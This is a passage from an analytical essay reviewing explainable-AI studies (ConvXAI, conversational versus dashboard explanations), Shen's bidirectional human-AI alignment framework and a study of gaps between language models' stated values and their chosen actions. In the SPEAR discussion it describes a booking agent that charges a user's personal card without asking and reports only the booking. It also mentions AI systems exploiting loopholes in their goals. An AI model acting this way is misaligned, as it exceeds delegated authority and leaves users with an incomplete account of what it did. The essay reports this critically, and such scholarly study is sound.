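The model's style score also improved slightly with both systems, and a little more with ConvXAI (3.18 against 3.05). The editor saw no improvement in quality with either system.

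People using ConvXAI submitted twice as often as those using SelectXAI, but their abstracts ended up with more unresolved comments about structure. Some of the extra submissions may therefore have been failed attempts, although Shen and colleagues treat edits and submissions as signs of productivity. The model's structure score starts at 5 and drops half a point for each comment, so the original abstracts had about 1.6 comments on average. After rewriting, about 1.4 remained with ConvXAI and 0.5 with SelectXAI. With eight texts per system, this difference could also be chance.

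The models' scores had almost no correlation with the editor's: −0.03 for quality and −0.12 for structure, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The comparison used only 24 texts, including the originals, and one editor, who was unlikely to be an expert in every field they covered, so a modest positive correlation is hard to rule out. Still, these results give no evidence that satisfying the models made an abstract better for a reader. Explaining the scores can't fix that, since an explanation only helps the writer satisfy the model. Shen and colleagues concluded that developers should align a model's feedback with human judgement before asking people to work with explanations of it, an idea Shen later built on.

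The study also couldn't show whether explanations help writers reject bad advice, because Shen and colleagues had chosen abstracts for which they judged the models' labels and quality scores to be correct.

### Explanation or ghostwriting?

Recordings of the sessions, unlike the survey, show what people asked for. Participants made 95 requests in the first study and 92 in the second. In the first study, they asked most often for similar sentences. In the second, they asked most often for counterfactuals, about twice as often as they had asked for similar sentences in the first. Seven of the eight participants used counterfactuals more than any other type of explanation. They largely stopped asking about the data and the models.

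This may not confirm the survey, in which counterfactual questions were common but rarely answered, because a counterfactual in ConvXAI is a finished sentence that the writer can paste into the abstract. One participant used counterfactuals when short of time, and preferred similar sentences when there was time to learn from them. ConvXAI's tips recommended asking for a counterfactual with the same label to get a paraphrase and improve the sentence's quality, but such a rewrite doesn't explain why the model chose that label.

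Shen and colleagues take the shift as a sign that users' needs change over time, but the task had also changed. In the first study, most people explored feedback on their own abstracts. In the second, they had to rewrite someone else's, a task for which finished sentences are useful. Users may therefore have chosen counterfactuals more for help with writing than to understand the structure model.

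### Does conversation improve understanding?

ConvXAI's studies measured how well people felt they understood the feedback. They did not test whether participants could predict what either model would do with a new sentence, although Shen had used prediction tasks in both crowd experiments.

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, measured both. They showed 120 people the predictions of three image classifiers and asked which classifier would be most accurate on new photos. The classifiers agreed on every photo shown, so only their explanations differed. Half the participants saw explanations from GradCAM and half from LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction to find the image regions that influenced it. At the start, people chose correctly about 82% of the time with GradCAM and 38% with LIME; guessing would give 33%. Yet the two groups rated their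 understanding about the same, which is a reason not to rely much on ConvXAI's 4.07.

Half of each group then chatted with what they believed was an AI system, while the others spent 15 minutes reading the explanations. The chat raised accuracy from 0.38 to 0.53 with LIME and from 0.82 to 0.92 with GradCAM. Reading made little difference. This is the best evidence that conversation can improve understanding, but the chat partner was a human expert. Zhang and colleagues had picked photos on which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations, so anyone who could interpret the highlights had a good chance of choosing the better classifier. The people who chatted asked mostly about the basics of machine learning and how the explanation methods work. Those who only read got written descriptions of the model and the explanation method, but couldn't ask about anything they found unclear.

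Software has done well at the simpler task of finding information. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared a chat system with a dashboard of charts and controls. In the study, 45 health workers answered questions about a model that predicts diabetes, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. With skipped questions counted as wrong, they got about 79% right with the chat and 49% with the dashboard. Because they could look up each answer as they went, the result shows that chat makes explanations easier to find, not that people could predict the model's output afterwards.

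*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, October 2026) reports a similar advantage in a small study. The researchers gave five people from health care the same explanations of a heart disease model by chat and by dashboard. When asked which feature had counted most for one patient, four answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients. But when asked to describe the heart disease model, one person described the chatbot's language model. The participants had no clear favourite, and the three the researchers interviewed wanted both in one tool.

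The results are less encouraging when people have to decide whether to follow the AI. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some saw only the advice. Others also had a dashboard, a chat with preset questions, a version of that chat that referred to their own reasons, or a chat run by GPT-4. The abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with conversation than with the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference in either. Explanations of every kind made people follow the AI more.

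| | Advice only | Dashboard | Preset chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

People who used the GPT-4 chat gave up correct answers significantly more often than those with the dashboard, and were no more likely to accept good corrections. They also did worst on the study's objective measure of understanding, which compared the features they had relied on with those that mattered most to the AI. That measure is imperfect because someone can know what the AI relies on and still disagree with it. The evidence that they relied too much on the AI is stronger. He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers gave people the illusion of understanding the system.

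*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the test that ConvXAI lacked. The researchers trained a bike-rental prediction model on too little data, so that it made systematic errors, and gave 42 people charts of how it used each feature. During practice rounds with feedback, half could ask a language model for help and half had a fixed page of questions and answers. Both groups then worked without help. The chat group correctly answered 50% of questions about the model's behaviour and identified 34% of its weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for the other group. Neither difference was significant, and the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted rentals. These results are preliminary, the sample was small, and participants made only modest use of the help. Both groups predicted rentals better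 than the model did, but no group practised without help, so practice and feedback alone may account for this.

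## How the findings entered the framework of bidirectional alignment

Explanations could not fix the mismatch between ConvXAI's scores and the editor's. Writers who disagreed with the models' feedback commonly ignored it, and Shen and colleagues warned that this could reduce their trust and satisfaction. They proposed aligning the models with human judgement before explaining them. For tasks where they thought some disagreement was inevitable, such as scientific writing, they also proposed letting people overrule the model. One participant had wanted to make the model ignore a comment he disagreed with, so that his score would be fairer.

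The first remedy is a small example of alignment, AI researchers' term for getting AI systems to do what people intend or value. The 2024 review that Shen led covers alignment on a much larger scale, along with what people need to learn about AI.

### Two directions and four questions

For the review, Shen and 23 co-authors selected 411 of 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024 in language processing, machine learning, human-computer interaction and related fields. Thirteen researchers sorted these by topic, and the framework is based on their categories. Shen and the co-authors criticize earlier research for mostly treating alignment as static and one-way, with developers fitting an AI system to people's goals. They call their alternative bidirectional human-AI alignment.

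| Direction | Research question |
|---|---|
| Aligning AI to humans | 1. Which human values have researchers studied for alignment, and how do people specify them? |
| Aligning AI to humans | 2. How can developers build those values into AI? |
| Aligning humans to AI | 3. How might people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI? |
| Aligning humans to AI | 4. How do people and society change their behaviour in response to AI? |

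Both directions involve explanations. In the first, explainability is one of the values people want from AI tools, along with others like accessibility. But explanations matter most to the third question, which the review divides into understanding AI and thinking critically about it.

Understanding covers training courses, general AI literacy, and explanations designed for their readers. Critical thinking covers decisions about when to rely on an AI system, audits for ethical problems, and what Shen and colleagues call recalibration. People recalibrate when they correct their mental model of how the system works or adjust their trust to match its record.

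The user whose classifier reported a shower curtain in her bathroom could go through all these steps. A heat map might show her that the label came from the rest of the room. She would then understand that the classifier relies on the setting, and stop relying on it indoors while still using it for photos of dogs. But any of these steps can fail. Workers in the 2020 experiments had heat maps and got worse at predicting the classifier, and people who discussed loan applications with GPT-4 often gave up correct answers when the AI was wrong. The review sorts papers by subject, so its categories don't show that explanations improve mental models, or that better mental models lead to better-placed trust.

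On the third question, Shen and colleagues also found that many studies explain why an AI system made a particular decision, but few teach people the general skills they need to use and criticise AI. In the chat experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants who could ask an expert about a classifier asked mostly about the basics of machine learning, which suggests that people notice this gap.

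### What the 2020 experiments can support

In the passage that justifies the framework, Shen and colleagues give two studies as examples, including Shen's first crowd study. They write that explanations which developers and researchers considered effective turned out not to be useful in "real-world scenarios of interactive AI error detection". This description makes the crowd study sound closer to real use than it was. The instructions told workers that the label was wrong, so they had no error to detect, and they could not question the classifier or ask for a different map as an explanation. The description also understates the result, since the maps made workers less accurate.

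Elsewhere, the review lists the study under the fourth question, as research on how AI affects people's decisions. The workers made no decisions, so the study would fit better under the third question.

The study does support the premise that nobody can tell whether an explanation helps people without trying it on them. The framework depends on this premise, because Shen and colleagues argue that some of AI's risks, and much of its practical quality, appear only when people interact with it. Their second example is a study by Li and colleagues, in which AI assistance changed how people saw their writing, how they went about it and how well they did. That supports a different premise, that using AI changes people, so a system that suits them today may not suit them later. The crowd experiments don't support this second premise, because Shen and Huang didn't follow the workers over time.

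The 2020 result also does not favour adapting people to AI. The obvious responses to a misleading map are to improve it or remove it. Training people to read maps better is another option, but in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, many participants stayed near chance after 20 practice rounds, even with perfectly placed highlights.

Much of the framework comes from outside Shen's experiments. Its account of why alignment is difficult draws on research about AI systems that exploit loopholes in the goals people set for them, a problem the experiments didn't cover. Its list of values adapts Schwartz's psychological theory, and the idea that technology and its users change each other comes from earlier writing on social agents.

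The passage does not mention ConvXAI, which would have been a better example of why the two directions belong together. Helping people understand ConvXAI's models was of limited use until someone improved the models.

### Adapting to AI or accepting it

The phrase "aligning humans to AI" is open to the objection that it could mean settling disagreements between people and an AI system by changing the people. A company facing resistance to its product could call that alignment. Some of the review's wording encourages this reading. One category is titled "Re-Calibrating Cognition to Align with AI", and the part on society's reactions mentions efforts to recalibrate acceptance and manage a backlash. According to the abstract, the second direction aims to help individuals and society adjust to advances in AI.

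The definition partly answers the objection because it includes criticism. It describes the second direction as supporting people in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to" AI. Under the third question, the review covers research on when to reject an AI system and calls for critical thinking instead of blind reliance. It also recommends future work on tools that would let people spot risky behaviour in an AI system and stop it, which there would be little reason to do if the aim were only to get people to accept AI.

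Still, the definition doesn't distinguish good adaptation from bad. A person who stops checking an assistant's work has adapted to it, and so has one who learns which of its answers need checking. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the review for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, doesn't make the distinction either. Its abstract describes this direction as adaptation to AI and leaves out critique, although its phrase "aligning humans with AI" sounds more equal than "to".

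*SPEAR*, a later position paper by Long and Chilton (2026), takes up the two-way view but counts human adaptation as alignment only when people's expectations and reliance match what the system can do. In one of its examples, a traveller tells a booking agent that she will fly from a different airport if it saves at least $100, and comes to expect the agent to remember this. If the agent can't reliably store preferences, her adaptation has made her picture of it less accurate. The agent could prevent the mistake by telling her that the preference applies to this booking only. On this view, users trusting an agent more or checking it less is not necessarily progress.

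Long and Chilton report no experiment, but Shen's early work suggests a way to apply their criterion. Forward simulation directly tests whether people's expectations of a system are right. By that standard, the 2020 saliency maps made people's expectations less accurate.

Accurate expectations aren't enough, though. Long and Chilton also describe an agent that finds the company's payment account has expired, charges a flight to the user's personal card without asking, and reports only that it has booked the flight. A user who had learned to expect this would understand the agent accurately, but it would still be making decisions she never delegated to it. Its developers have to fix that, so work in the second direction can't replace work in the first.

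Other researchers have read the framework in the critical sense. *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) describes aligning humans to AI as helping users understand how a system's data and concepts differ from their own, and when the difference calls for trust, scepticism or intervention. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) also calls for alignment research to study people and models as they change together. It adds that people form preferences while they interact with AI, so alignment can't consist only of satisfying preferences that developers collected beforehand. Tongshuang Wu co-wrote both this paper and the ConvXAI paper.

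### From explanations to stated values

Shen still puts explanations first when she presents her work as a whole. The abstract of her online talk *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment via Interaction* starts with gaps in how people understand AI decisions, then covers why many explanation methods fall short and the interactive systems she built in response. This is roughly the argument she made in 2022. Her newer work on using people's feedback to improve AI and her research on values come after it.

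Shen told NYU Shanghai that thinking of alignment as two-way had led her to ask "align for what?" The review's answer was values, but she found little systematic work on whether models act on the values they state. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested this and won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

Shen and colleagues combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, and tested models on 56 values in each of the 132 settings. They first asked a model how far it agreed with a value in that setting. In a separate task, they had it choose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. They worded each question eight ways and averaged the answers. For health care in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with "social power", which means control over others, but then chose to decide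 which health care provider the family would visit and make sure everyone complied.

Shen and colleagues found 4,383 mismatches in 29,568 comparisons across four models, or about 15%. The F1 scores, their main measure, look much worse, ranging from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. This is probably because they coded disagreement with a value as 1 and agreement as 0. F1 normally scores only the cases coded 1, and GPT-4o-mini, for one, disagreed with few values, so its score doesn't mean that it acts on its stated values only 56% of the time. Shen and colleagues conclude that models generally act in line with their stated values, with notable gaps where a model states disagreement with a value.

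All four models are now old, and the "actions" are choices between written descriptions. Each model was prompted to suppose it came from the country in question. NYU Shanghai presents the Nigerian case as a home assistant that takes over a family's health decisions, but the study didn't test such an assistant. A model working as an agent might behave differently.

The study also tests explanations, but on GPT-4o-mini rather than people. GPT-4o-mini was given the action another model had chosen and predicted whether that model had said it agreed with the value. In some conditions it was also given highlights on the words that expressed the value, or a written explanation of the action. The table gives the F1 scores of its predictions.

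| Model whose stated values GPT-4o-mini predicted | Action only | With highlights | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.778 | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.820 |

This is weak evidence for Shen and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help to predict gaps between values and actions. The explanations came from the dataset of actions, so they were not the tested models' accounts of their own choices. They also name the value. According to the explanation in the Nigerian example, the action reflects "the value of Social Power", so GPT-4o-mini learns which value the action represents but not why the other model chose it. Where there is a gap, the model's statement is the opposite of what the action and its explanation suggest, so the explanation could make the prediction worse. The published scores don't separate these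 cases from the rest. The task was also to predict statements from actions, whereas a user who hears a model's stated values wants to know how it will act.

The warning about stated values is better supported. Someone who trusts a model's statements about its values can be misled, much like someone who trusts a convincing heat map. Shen and colleagues advise people to watch what models do as well. In the framework's terms, this means recalibrating trust. The review had already called for research on how to explain the values of AI systems and adjust people's expectations to them.

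Shen told NYU Shanghai that she next wants to study how models trade one value off against another, and how to fit AI systems to communities with different values. These plans lean towards the first direction.

Explanations have a smaller place in the community Shen has helped to build. In 2025, one event on bidirectional alignment drew more than 100 submissions and another drew more than 100 participants. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), written for a third event, at the CHI conference in April 2026, lists explanation systems among several ways for people to steer and critique AI. Critique is again prominent, since Shen and her colleagues want people to "critically engage with and evolve alongside AI systems". How to measure success is one of the workshop's open questions, and they suggest measuring trust, among other effects. Trust alone would be a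 poor guide, because misleading explanations can raise it, as in the experiment that Buçinca and colleagues cite.
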